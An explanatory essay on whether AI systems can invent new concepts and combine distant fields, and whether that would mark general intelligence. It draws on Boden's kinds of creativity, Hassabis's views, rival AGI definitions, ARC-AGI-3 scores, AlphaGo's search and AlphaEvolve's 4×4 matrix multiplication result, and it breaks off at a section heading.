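# Whether AI systems could invent new concepts and connect distant fields, and whether that would mark general intelligence

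## What separates solving a problem, inventing something new and connecting distant fields?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can win at board games, prove theorems and propose experiments, nearly always in response to a question from a person. Inventing a new game, scientific theory or mathematical concept is a different task, and long before today's systems existed, researchers in computer science, psychology and philosophy were arguing over whether AI could do it. The question bears on what people mean by artificial general intelligence (AGI). Demis Hassabis, who co-founded the laboratory DeepMind in 2010 and now runs Google DeepMind, told CMSWire that he uses the term for a system with all the cognitive capabilities humans have, including the highest levels of creativity. Playing the board game Go superbly does not meet his standard, but inventing a game as elegant as Go or a theory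 as deep as general relativity would, if the system could do such things across many fields.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, each trying to surround more territory than the other. The rules are short, but the game has about 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions, more than there are atoms in the universe, as Hassabis noted in his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI* (2024). Go illustrates three different achievements. The first is playing the game well, which many people do. The second is finding a strategy that nobody has played before, which happens occasionally. DeepMind's program AlphaGo did this in 2016 with move 37 of a game against the champion Lee Sedol. The third is inventing the game itself, which someone did more than two thousand years ago.

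Playing a game well is problem solving, which means answering a question that someone else has posed, using accepted concepts and a known standard of success. Creating the game is invention, which means originating the question, concept, rules or theory itself, with a result that is both new and valuable. A new strategy for an existing game is hard to classify as either, and much of the argument about today's AI concerns cases like it.

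Connecting distant fields, or cross-domain synthesis, means combining knowledge from separate fields to get a result that no single field had alone. Go is not a good example because nothing outside the board affects who wins. In the Indian Institute of Science's *Fireside Chat* (2026), Hassabis gave his own company as an example because it began by combining neuroscience, engineering and machine learning. He expects many of the best modern inventions to come from work that combines two or more subjects.

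### What makes a result creative

The late cognitive scientist Margaret Boden (2004), in *Creativity in a Nutshell*, defined creativity as the capacity to produce ideas or objects that are new, surprising and valuable. Most of this literature starts from her definition, and hardly anyone disputes that creativity requires novelty and value. Shahhosseini, Marioriyad and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation*, explain that scientific ideas need both because new ideas without value are arbitrary or incoherent, and valuable ideas that aren't new are redundant. In Go, for example, someone who places stones at random will soon reach a position no one has ever seen, but it will be worthless, while someone who recites a textbook opening plays good moves that are not new.

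Surprise is a more doubtful condition for creativity. Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, point out that the "standard definition" in psychology, due to Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger, requires only originality and effectiveness. They see patent law as a case for also requiring surprise, because an invention must be useful, previously undisclosed and not obvious to someone ordinarily skilled in the field. But surprise depends on the audience, since a move that surprises a club player may not surprise a professional. It seems safer to treat surprise as a sign of how creative a result is than as a requirement. Boden herself preferred to ask how creative an idea is, and in which ways, rather than whether it is creative at all.

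Runco has since proposed two further criteria for creativity, authenticity (acting from one's own beliefs and motives) and intent, and he judges AI output to be a kind of "pseudo-creativity". Budd and Scarfe (2026), who report his view in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated*, are not sure that creative reasoning needs either. They point out that a jet aeroplane flies nothing like an albatross, yet nobody calls that pseudo-flying. Runco's two criteria concern the maker, so inspecting the finished product cannot settle whether they are met.

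Boden distinguishes psychological creativity, where the idea is new to the person who has it, from historical creativity, where nobody has had it before. If a twelve-year-old who has never read *Macbeth* compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve, she has done something imaginative, even though Shakespeare made the comparison first. The same is true of a beginner at Go who works out alone a capturing trick that every manual contains.

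Anyone who claims that an AI has made a discovery is claiming historical novelty, meaning that nobody had the idea before. Psychological novelty, meaning that the idea is new to the system itself, is better evidence of what the system can do. It is hard to establish for a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, because the training text may include almost the whole web, and an idea that looks like the model's own may already be in that text. Hassabis has proposed training a system only on knowledge from before 1911 to see whether it reaches general relativity, which in Boden's terms is a test of psychological creativity.

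### Boden's three kinds

Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. Boden's scientific example is a physicist comparing an atom to the solar system. The comparison has value because there is an intelligible connection between the two ideas, since in both, small bodies circle a heavy one. Combining ideas at random is easy, especially for a computer, but finding pairs with such a connection requires a rich store of knowledge and many ways of moving around in it.

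*Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (Schapiro, Jagadish and colleagues, 2025) divides combinatorial creativity into association, analogy and blending. Association follows a chain of links, such as from Einstein to the violin to Mozart. Analogy maps the relations in one domain onto another, for example by comparing the immune system's role in the body to national defence's role in a nation. Blending combines parts of two ideas into a third with properties of its own, as "cyborg" does with organism and machine. Most cross-domain synthesis is a form of combinatorial creativity, as is bisociation, the writer Arthur Koestler's older account of how ideas from separate domains meet.

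The other two kinds depend on what Boden calls a conceptual space, the rules and assumptions that determine which ideas are possible in a field. Exploratory creativity searches within such a space. A chemist who identifies another molecule of a known type is exploring, and Boden notes that for some types chemists have already found every possible molecule. Noughts and crosses has also been fully explored, but chess and Go are far too large for that. She does not look down on this kind of work, which she says all professional scientists and artists do.

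Transformational creativity changes the conceptual space itself, so that people can have ideas the old rules excluded. Non-Euclidean geometry is a clear scientific example. For about two thousand years, geometers assumed that exactly one parallel to a given line passes through any point not on that line. In the early nineteenth century, a few mathematicians dropped this assumption, kept the others, and arrived at a consistent geometry in which the angles of a triangle add up to less than 180 degrees, which is impossible under Euclid's rules.

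In Boden's scheme, good play explores the conceptual space of Go, while the inventor of Go created a new space. AlphaGo's move 37 was exploration if the space is defined by the rules, because it broke none of them. But a style of professional play is also a conceptual space in Boden's sense, and David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, told MIT Technology Review that the move was "outside of the expected way of playing Go". Relative to that style, the move looks more like a small transformation.

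### Hassabis's grades

Hassabis divides creativity into three tiers: interpolation, extrapolation and invention. Budd and Scarfe trace this scheme to a 2023 panel at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Interpolation produces something that lies between known examples, and extrapolation produces something that lies beyond them. In a later conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) published, Hassabis called AlphaGo's strategies novel and said they were the sign he had been waiting for before applying AI to science, but added that "there's more levels of creativity than that". Albergotti (2026), in *the link between AI for art and AI for science*, reports that Hassabis places at the top level a system that formulates a new concept, one that does not just extrapolate from what people already know.

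The top categories in the two schemes, Hassabis's invention and Boden's transformation, are similar, and excellent play does not qualify as either. The lower categories differ because Hassabis's tiers depend on distance from known examples, while Boden's kinds depend on what happens to the rules. A point between known examples and a point beyond them can both lie inside the same conceptual space, so Boden's exploration covers two of Hassabis's tiers.

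Combination, however, has no tier of its own. A result that joins two distant fields might use only known material and still be new to both, and it isn't clear whether that counts as modest interpolation or serious invention. AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, is hard to fit into the tiers for a different reason. It learned Go entirely by playing against itself, so although its strategies can be compared with human play, it had no human examples to interpolate between or extrapolate from.

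Franceschelli and Musolesi use another term, hyperpolation, which helps connect the schemes. If the known examples are dots on a sheet of paper, interpolation picks a point between the dots, extrapolation picks one further out on the sheet, and hyperpolation picks one off the sheet. Hyperpolation alters or drops one or more of the dimensions that define the domain, and they regard this as the essence of transformational creativity.

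### Why the boundaries are disputed

One can always redescribe a transformation as a search in a larger space. *Universe of Thoughts* (Suzuki and Banaei-Kashani, 2025) does this explicitly when it turns Boden's three kinds of creativity into procedures for a language model. It defines the space of admissible solutions, *S*(*P*, *H*, *R*), as everything that addresses a problem *P* while satisfying fixed requirements *H* and changeable rules *R*. Exploration keeps *R* constant and looks for new solutions near the ones already found. Transformation searches first for a different set of rules, *R′*, and then for a solution under *R′*.

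The invention of Go fits the formula fairly easily. *P* is the need for a game that stays interesting for a lifetime, *H* is the requirement that two people can play it by hand, and *R* is the rules of some older game. In these terms, the inventor searched among sets of rules and found a good one. A sceptic can make any breakthrough sound like mere search this way, and an enthusiast can do the reverse.

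The redescription is logically sound, but it doesn't remove the hard part. Nearly every possible set of rules gives an unplayable game, and nothing in the space identifies the good ones. Somebody also has to define the larger space before it can be searched, which Franceschelli and Musolesi consider a highly creative task in itself. In Suzuki and Banaei-Kashani's new tasks, the model could change the assumptions behind a solution, but the researchers chose the problem *P*, such as devising a traffic policy for a one-lane bridge or an electricity tariff that lowers peak demand.

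Boden made a similar point about much older software in 2004. Programs could already alter their own rules, which she thought was relatively easy. She saw the difficulty as stating human values clearly enough for a program to choose among the results. In the evolving computer art she describes, a person therefore picks the best images in each generation.

There is no firm boundary between combination and invention. Einstein, whom Schapiro and colleagues quote, thought "combinatory play" was the essential feature of productive thought. The founders of non-Euclidean geometry kept most of Euclid's axioms. Blending combines existing concepts by definition, yet it produces a concept that neither parent contained. Any invention can be broken down into older pieces if the pieces are small enough, since every theorem is an arrangement of familiar symbols. So the criticism that an AI system "only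 recombines" means very little until the critic specifies the pieces. It has force if the pieces are two whole ideas from two published papers, but if they are words, it applies equally to human inventors such as Einstein.

Researchers also apply Boden's labels in different ways. Franceschelli and Musolesi hold that the output alone is enough to identify the kind of creativity. Shahhosseini and colleagues assign the kinds by the method that produced the idea, and warn that these assignments describe tendencies and may not hold for any one result. The same AI-generated hypothesis could therefore be called combinational in one paper and transformational in another, even if the researchers agree on the facts.

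### How a language model is trained, and what a verifier does

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Software splits a huge body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and training adjusts the numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. After a great many adjustments, the model can write. The software draws a token from the predicted probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats.

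A second, shorter stage called reinforcement learning usually follows. The model produces whole answers, each answer receives a score, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. The scores may come from people's preferences or from an automatic check.

A verifier is a program, proof checker or experiment that scores a proposed answer without human judgement. In Go, the rules serve as the verifier because they determine who has won. Hassabis said at Stanford that DeepMind began with games partly because they have "clear objective functions". A system with a reliable score can try millions of possibilities and keep what works. Verifiers exist for many tasks in mathematics, programming and engineering. But a verifier measures only the kind of value that somebody built into it, and that usually doesn't include novelty. For example, it can establish that a player won a game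 of Go, but not whether Go is a better game than one with different rules.

### What one can still ask of a result

Because these kinds overlap and the meanings of their labels shift, it is more useful to ask three questions about any result credited to an AI: who posed the question, who supplied the concept, and who judged the answer? Readers can answer these without deciding whether a computer can "really" be creative, which Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, regarded as a matter for philosophy, not science.

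Posing the question may be the largest part of the work. Franceschelli and Musolesi quote Einstein and the physicist Leopold Infeld, who wrote that formulating a problem "is often more essential than its solution". Hassabis makes the same distinction when he says AGI would have to come up with a breakthrough conjecture as well as solve one. At the Indian Institute of Science, he attributed the ability to ask the right question to taste, which he said was probably the hardest thing in science and probably the hardest for machines to mimic.

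People set AlphaGo the problem of winning at Go and supplied the rules, but the program came up with the strategic idea in move 37. The rules determined who won, although it took human experts to recognise that the move was special. Whoever invented Go both posed the problem and came up with the concept of the game, and had no formal way to check whether it was good, only whether other people wanted to play.

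A person and a language model often share credit for a result, and the prompt is the first place to check who contributed what. Franceschelli and Musolesi report that original outputs are associated with original prompts, and that without a specific, well-chosen prompt the output tends to become generic. This matters most for cross-domain synthesis. If a biologist asks a model to apply a named technique from statistical physics to a named problem in cell biology, the biologist has made the connection, though the model may still do difficult and valuable work. The model makes the connection when the biologist describes only the problem and the model introduces the physics.

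## Why would invention and synthesis mark general intelligence?

In 1843, Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" but could do whatever people knew how to order it to do. She supposed it might even compose elaborate music if someone could put the rules of harmony into a form it could handle, but in her view the originality would belong to whoever wrote the instructions.

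Alan Turing answered two versions of the objection in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). To the claim that a machine can never do anything really new, he replied by asking who could be certain that their own original work had not simply grown out of what their teachers taught them. To the claim that a machine can never take us by surprise, he replied that machines surprised him all the time, often because he had carelessly worked out what they would do. He thought that people who denied that machines could surprise us were assuming that anyone who knows a fact sees all its consequences at once. He also proposed building a machine that learns, whose teacher would often have little idea what was going on inside it.

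Later work has supported the proposal about learning. AlphaGo, for example, played move 37 without being told to. But surprise is a weak test, because a system can surprise its makers while they still supply the goal and the rules. Turing's reply therefore leaves open part of Lovelace's objection, which is whether a machine can originate the things that people have so far had to give it. Lovelace took it as a plain fact that the engine could not. Hassabis has made the question part of a test for AGI.

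### Hassabis's argument

Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, gave the fullest version in an interview for the journal *Dædalus*, *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026). The interviewer was his colleague James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google.

He argues from the human brain, which he calls the only existence proof we know of for general intelligence. Human minds evolved for hunting and gathering, yet people used them to devise the scientific method and build telescopes, jets and computers. He concludes that we won't know for sure that we have built a fully general system until it can match everything we know this brain architecture can do, including inventing general relativity and the game of Go.

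As stated, this argument is about how to be certain that a system is general, and it gives less support to a claim about what general intelligence is. The brain is the only known example, so nobody can tell which of its achievements are essential to generality and which are incidental, and the cautious course is to demand all of them. A system that fell short of the full list could still be general, but we wouldn't be sure.

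Hassabis also makes a theoretical argument that compares the brain to a Turing machine, an idealised computer that could run any algorithm given unlimited time and memory. A brain that approximates one could in principle learn anything computable, although every finite system has to specialise to some degree. On this view, inventions matter because they show how far a mind can go beyond what evolution prepared it for.

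Human brains did not invent new concepts unaided. People had much the same brains for tens of thousands of years before anyone devised the scientific method, and Einstein relied on Bernhard Riemann's geometry and on mathematical help from his friend Marcel Grossmann. An AI system should therefore be compared with a brain that has libraries, colleagues and plenty of time. Hassabis partly allows for this, since he counts our ability to build tools as part of what makes the brain general. But then it seems fair to let an AI system use tools and notes too.

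Manyika asked whether people would recognize AGI through a battery of tests or through an unmistakable spark, like move 37. Hassabis wanted both. He would look for several clear inventions, such as new physics or a conjecture that mathematicians agree is deeply meaningful, but these would only make the system a candidate. Researchers would then have to check it exhaustively for flaws. He said the average person could easily find things that large language models couldn't do, including learning a new game, playing chess to an amateur level and continuing to learn. He added that the models could solve very hard olympiad problems and then make mistakes in elementary mathematics when a question was worded slightly differently.

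Hassabis doesn't list synthesis as a separate condition for AGI, but he admires polymaths such as Aristotle and Leonardo da Vinci because they saw no boundaries between subjects, which let them find connections between distant ones. He expects the biggest advances of the next ten to twenty years to come from such combinations, and thinks AI will help by finding what different fields have in common. There is a decent reason to make synthesis a condition. A system that did well in every field separately might be little more than a collection of specialists, and a result that depends on two fields at once is evidence against that. This evidence is weaker for a language model than for a person, however. Human polymaths are rare partly because life is short, whereas a language model is trained on text from nearly every subject. Judging which of the countless possible connections are worth pursuing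 is harder than acquiring that breadth of knowledge.

In the *Dædalus* interview, Hassabis said he didn't think today's systems were close to AGI. In August 2026, when he stepped down as chief executive to become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of its parent company, he wrote that he felt AGI was "close at hand", according to AFP's *Google-Parent Alphabet Shakes Up AI Division, Demis Hassabis Becomes Company's Chief Scientist* (2026).

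### Definitions that set no such bar

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Very little paid work involves inventing games or physical theories, so a system could meet this definition by doing accounts, writing software and handling insurance claims better than people do, even if it never had an important new scientific idea. The word "most" also allows the system to be very bad at some jobs, which Hassabis's check for flaws would not.

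*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris, Shane Legg and colleagues at Google DeepMind, takes a different approach. It grades systems on how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they cover. A "competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, a "virtuoso" the 99th, and a "superhuman" one outperforms everyone. The paper rates AlphaGo as a virtuoso, but only at a narrow task, and puts the chatbots of 2023 at the lowest level of general AI, "emerging". It suggests creativity as one of many things a benchmark could measure. But percentiles are a poor measure of rare achievements. If fewer than one skilled adult in a hundred ever originates an important theory, a system can reach the 99th percentile without originating one.

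*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, sets the standard for general intelligence at the abilities of a well-educated adult. It scores ten broad abilities from a leading psychological theory of human intelligence, including reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, visual processing and long-term memory, and gives each a tenth of the total. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model in August 2025, scored a little under 60% overall and zero for storing long-term memories. The test closest to invention measures how fluently a system produces ideas. Most adults can do this, and it falls far short of producing a good theory.

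François Chollet's definition has had the most influence on testing. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce that skill by giving a system enough training data or built-in knowledge. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it gets. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests Chollet devised, accordingly defines AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

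That is closer to Hassabis's view than the other three are. Someone who learns efficiently can handle situations nobody prepared them for, and invention happens in such situations. But learning an unfamiliar game is still different from creating one.

### What ARC-AGI-3 measures, and where it stands

ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 consist of visual puzzles in which the test-taker infers a rule from a few examples and applies it to a new case. ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, consists of small turn-based games without instructions. A player must experiment to learn what the controls do and what counts as winning, then plan how to do it. Human testers can solve all the games. ARC Prize lists Muse Spark Open, a model Meta released in October 2026, at 89.0% on ARC-AGI-1 but 0.42% on ARC-AGI-3, so the newer test measures something the older ones missed.

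In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software that shows the model the state of the game, passes on its moves and determines what it retains between them. ARC Prize's Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's internal reasoning from one request to the next, and it condenses a long history to fit in the model's working memory, a process called compaction.

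A person playing an unfamiliar video game who forgot everything after each move except what was on a notepad could still win, but would waste a lot of effort working things out again. The results are consistent with this. When ARC Prize reduced the model's reasoning effort from the maximum to medium, its score fell from 62.7% to 38.6% on the Standard harness, but only from 98.6% to 98.4% on the Provider Adapter. (The 99.9% came from a setting in between.) The Standard runs also cost more, at about $26,000 for the best one compared with $19,000 on the Provider Adapter.

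OpenAI had complained about this in July, after its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. The company argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that agents do best when they remember what they have done. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that its official scores exclude provider-specific settings to keep the comparison fair.

Both positions are reasonable because they concern different comparisons. The Standard score is suited to ranking companies' models against each other. The Provider Adapter score seems better for comparing a model with people, since human players remember their previous moves and the adapter gives the model no information about how a game works. On that comparison, ARC Prize found that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Astra worked out the mechanics of unfamiliar games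 as logical rules and developed its own shorthand to keep track of them. Within a year, then, being unable to learn a new game no longer belonged on Hassabis's list of easy failures, at least for small games like these.

Scores have since risen further. In November 2026, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports a different order on the Standard harness, where Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%. In the foundation's separate competition, where winning programs are open source and run offline, the best score was 72.56%, and the $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed.

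ARC Prize has not declared that AGI has arrived, despite near-perfect scores. Faisal reports that it is preparing ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027 to test what the organisers call the invention gap, and *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes the test's subject as open-ended innovation. ARC Prize began with a definition that never mentioned invention and now wants to test for it, which gives Hassabis some support. A sceptic could reply that ARC Prize is changing the standard because AI has met the old one, although it has always described its series as a way of measuring whatever gap remains between AI and AGI.

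OpenAI's definition is about work, which neither Astra score measures directly. EconoTimes (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not published a score for Astra on GDPval, its own test of professional tasks.

### Is invention necessary?

Ordinary people are our model of what "general intelligence" means, and almost none of them have invented a game like Go, so general intelligence can't require that kind of invention.

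Hassabis's reply is implicit in his standard, which is what the human brain can do. Individual people are only samples of that. We say that humans can run a mile in under four minutes, even though very few of us can. Einstein's brain had the same basic architecture as everyone else's, so his work shows what that architecture can do.

Unlike a person, an AI system can run as thousands of copies at once. Its developer can give each copy a different problem or starting point and keep the best result. It isn't obvious that one system should have to match a whole species, but if none of those copies ever produces an important new concept, the excuse that most people don't either becomes less convincing.

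Still, the reply doesn't quite show that invention is necessary for general intelligence. Suppose a system could do everything a bright, well-educated adult can do, including learning a new profession, but never had an idea of historical importance. Hendrycks and colleagues would call it AGI, but Hassabis would not. Much of that disagreement is about how to define the term, and an economist worried about jobs has good reason to define it differently from a physicist hoping for a theory of quantum gravity.

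The better defence of Hassabis's criterion is that invention is evidence of general intelligence. Every test consists of questions that somebody already knew how to ask, and once it is public, developers can train their systems on similar questions. Preparing a system to produce an idea that nobody has had is much harder. An invention can therefore show that a system is able to go beyond its training material, while a high test score might only appear to show this.

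The necessity claim is more plausible in a weaker form, which says that general intelligence requires invention only in Boden's psychological sense, meaning ideas that are new to the inventor if not to the world. Children make up playground games, and most adults have at some point improvised a tool or coined a word. A system that could never do anything like this would lack something that nearly every human has.

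### Is it sufficient?

Invention alone is not enough to show general intelligence. A program that searched through possible board games and found an excellent one might be unable to read a sentence. Hassabis therefore asks for inventions across many fields and adds the check for flaws.

Current systems show why he needs the check. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol proved a longstanding conjecture in mathematics, yet the same model scored 7.8% on puzzle games that people can solve. A November 2026 test of AI models controlling a simulated humanoid robot produced a similar contrast. Laurente-Ticong reported in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, could play a toy piano, but none of the nine models got any laundry into the washing machine.

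Some of this unevenness comes from the setup around the model. OpenAI tripled its ARC-AGI-3 scores by changing two settings. In a separate experiment with real robot arms, which Laurente-Ticong also describes, better control software raised the same Astra model's success rate at standing up three bottles from 50% to 100%. Loading a washing machine also mostly requires grasping, which arguably falls outside the cognitive abilities Hassabis has in mind.

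Other failures are harder to excuse. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz judged that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty telling what the user wanted. This is one commentator's opinion, though he says most of the feedback he saw was also negative. OpenAI reports in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents' success rates also varied widely within a single line of work. The agents succeeded without help at 79% of tasks monitoring a model's training, but at only 25% of tasks writing the code that serves finished models to users. The coding tasks may be harder for people too, so this gap doesn't show that the agents are uneven by human standards.

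Continual learning is a clearer gap. A person who masters a game still knows it days later, whereas Astra retains its reasoning only during the game it is playing. In *Inside Google DeepMind's AI Strategy*, Hassabis, then chief executive, told Kantrowitz that this problem "has not been cracked yet".

Humans would fail the check for flaws if it were strict enough. Alexander Grothendieck, one of the greatest mathematicians of the twentieth century, is said to have offered 57 (3 × 19) as an example of a prime number, although Hassabis said that a human mathematician would not stumble over elementary mathematics the way these systems do. The check also can't cover every possible task. A workable version would test whether a system's mistakes are more frequent or more damaging than those of competent people.

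### A threshold or a gradient?

Hassabis talks as if there were a threshold for general intelligence. Most of the alternatives use a scale instead. Morris and colleagues define levels, Hendrycks and colleagues give a percentage, and Chollet's measure of efficiency can take any value. Invention also seems to be a matter of degree. Many cases fall between a trivial change to noughts and crosses and the creation of Go, including good new card games and variants of chess, and there is no natural place to draw a boundary. Hassabis also asks for "several examples" without saying how many.

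So the threshold is probably a choice. That doesn't make it useless, since examiners also have to choose a pass mark, but it means that two people could agree on everything a system has done and still disagree about whether it is AGI. It is more informative to say what the system would have to show. To meet Hassabis's combined standard, with synthesis made explicit, it would have to:

1. produce several inventions in different fields, each new to the world, that specialists judge to be important;
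2. originate the question or the central concept itself, so that the decisive step is not already in someone's prompt;
3. reach at least some of these results by connecting fields that people had kept apart;
4. handle the ordinary range of human cognitive tasks about as reliably as a competent person, including reworded questions and unfamiliar games, and remember what it learns;
5. do all this as one system, with no more help from people than a human scientist gets from colleagues.

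Researchers can start on the fourth item at any time, but the first may take them years because the value of a new idea is often unclear when it appears. Einstein completed general relativity in 1915, but astronomers did not measure the bending of starlight it predicted until 1919. A system could likewise meet the standard some time before anyone could tell that it had.

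## How do current systems produce anything new?

Current systems get new results by generating many candidates and keeping the ones that score well. In AlphaGo the candidates were moves, in DeepMind's later system AlphaEvolve they are computer programs, and in the training of language models they are written answers. How far a system can get from familiar ideas depends on where its candidates come from, how often it receives a score, and what people set in advance.

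### Self-play with search

AlphaGo combined two neural networks with a search. DeepMind trained the policy network on millions of positions from games between strong human players to estimate how likely such a player was to make each move. Versions of the program then played against each other, and DeepMind used those games to train the value network to estimate who would win from a given position.

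Before each move, AlphaGo explored a large number of possible continuations. At every point in a continuation it followed the move with the highest value of

*Q* + *c* × *P* / (1 + *N*)

Here *Q* is how well the move has turned out in the continuations tried so far, *P* is the probability that the policy network gives it, *N* is the number of times the search has tried it, and *c* controls how much the second term counts. At first the second term dominates, so the search tries moves that a human might play. As *N* grows for those moves, the second term shrinks and *Q* matters more. When the search ended, AlphaGo played the move it had tried most often.

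In its second game against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played move 37 on the fifth line from the edge. Professionals rarely play that kind of move so far from the edge, and DeepMind put the chance of a human playing it at about one in 10,000. AlphaGo's search initially gives a move with that probability a thousandth of the exploration bonus it gives a move that humans play one time in ten, so the search explores the unlikely move thoroughly only if the few continuations it tries look very good.

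Most moves that a strong player would almost never make are blunders, so the move's low probability was not an achievement in itself. AlphaGo's contribution was to work out that this one was good. People had supplied the rules, the goal and the examples of human play. Pushmeet Kohli, who set up Google DeepMind's science programme, wrote in *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed* (2026) that such moves proved AI could transcend human intuition. That seems right, but only about human intuitions of which moves are worth playing.

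AlphaGo's successors became stronger without human examples. Self-play still requires the rules, because the program must be able to simulate the game exactly and determine who won.

Mathematics written in a formal language offers something similar, and DeepMind used this in AlphaProof, which combines a language model with the learning method behind AlphaZero. As Kohli describes it, a second model translated ordinary problem statements into Lean, a programming language that lets software check proofs. AlphaProof then searched for proofs or disproofs of millions of these statements, and each verified proof became training material for its language model. During a mathematics contest, it also generated variations of the contest problems and trained on those until it could solve the originals. AlphaProof therefore produced new problems, but only as steps towards solving the ones an examiner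 had set.

### Evolution over programs

FunSearch, which DeepMind introduced in 2023, and its successor AlphaEvolve apply the same idea to code. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a loop that runs without human help once somebody has started it:

1. The system picks a program from a database of earlier attempts, along with a few others to serve as inspiration.
2. It puts their code and scores into a prompt and asks a language model for an improvement.
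3. The language model replies with edits, which the system applies to the chosen program.
4. An evaluator, which the user has written, runs the new program and scores it.
5. The new program and its score go into the database, and the loop starts again.

If the system kept only the best program, it would soon be making tiny changes to a single idea. The database therefore preserves good programs of different kinds, partly by letting separate populations develop side by side. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a larger study of AlphaEvolve, compares the process to natural selection, with the language model supplying mutations and the evaluator determining fitness. But these mutations are much more likely to be sensible than random changes, because the model was trained on a vast amount of human code.

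According to Novikov and colleagues, FunSearch evolved a single function of 10 to 20 lines, needed millions of samples from its language model, and did not improve with a larger model. AlphaEvolve can rewrite files of several hundred lines, needs only thousands of samples, and does better with stronger models. This suggests that FunSearch's results depended mostly on the scoring, while AlphaEvolve's also depend on the quality of the model's proposals.

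### Multiplying two 4×4 matrices

AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. This involves multiplying entries and adding up the products. The standard method takes eight multiplications for 2×2 matrices, but in 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to use seven by adding some entries together first. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 grid of 2×2 blocks, so using his method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications, compared with 64 for the standard method.

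Every method of this type corresponds to a way of writing one fixed object, the tensor *T* that encodes matrix multiplication, as a sum of simple terms:

*T* = *u*₁⊗*v*₁⊗*w*₁ + … + *u*ᵣ⊗*v*ᵣ⊗*w*ᵣ

Each term is one multiplication. Its *u* determines which entries of the first matrix to add, *v* does the same for the second matrix, and *w* determines where the product goes in the answer. A sum with fewer terms gives a faster method, so the task is to minimize *r*.

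AlphaEvolve evolved a program to search for these numbers instead of searching for them directly. It started from a standard program that generated random numbers and repeatedly adjusted them to reduce the error. The evaluator ran each new version from several random starts and recorded the smallest *r* that version reached and how often it reached it. The evaluator also rounded the numbers to whole or half values, so that a method counted only if it was exact. Over 15 mutations, the language model added random noise to help the program explore, shrank the starting values, and introduced a penalty for numbers far from whole or half values. The resulting program found a method with 48 multiplications.

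The saving of one multiplication compounds when the method is applied to blocks within blocks. Multiplying two 1,024×1,024 matrices takes 48⁵ multiplications instead of 49⁵, or about 255 million instead of 282 million, which is 10% fewer. This may not save time, because additions take time too. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) gives a version with 204 other operations alongside the 48 multiplications, and does not claim that it runs faster in practice.

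Novikov and colleagues say that nobody had beaten 49 multiplications in 56 years, counting only methods that work for ordinary numbers and can be reused on larger matrices. An earlier AI system had reached 47, but only in arithmetic limited to 0 and 1. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) notes that somebody else had already announced a result similar to AlphaEvolve's. It also converts AlphaEvolve's method, which used complex numbers, into one that needs only fractions.

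The starting program that people gave AlphaEvolve already used complex numbers. Allowing them enlarges the set of possible methods, and a mathematician who thought of doing so would deserve some credit. People also posed the problem, decided to treat it as a tensor, and chose the score. AlphaEvolve found a better way of searching and used it to find the method.

The same division of labour holds for AlphaEvolve's other results. Novikov and colleagues tried it on more than 50 mathematical problems, and it matched the best known answer in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%. In 11 dimensions, for example, it fitted 593 spheres around a central one of the same size, one more than the previous record. Some gains were tiny, such as lowering a bound in one of Paul Erdős's problems from 0.380926 to 0.380924. The mathematicians Terence Tao and Javier Gómez-Serrano suggested most of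 the open problems it made progress on and advised on how to formulate them. AlphaEvolve also found a rule for assigning jobs to machines that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity.

*CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine problems, so the method does not depend on anything secret at Google. Setting up a problem is still laborious. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions, work that a count of discoveries leaves out.

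### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

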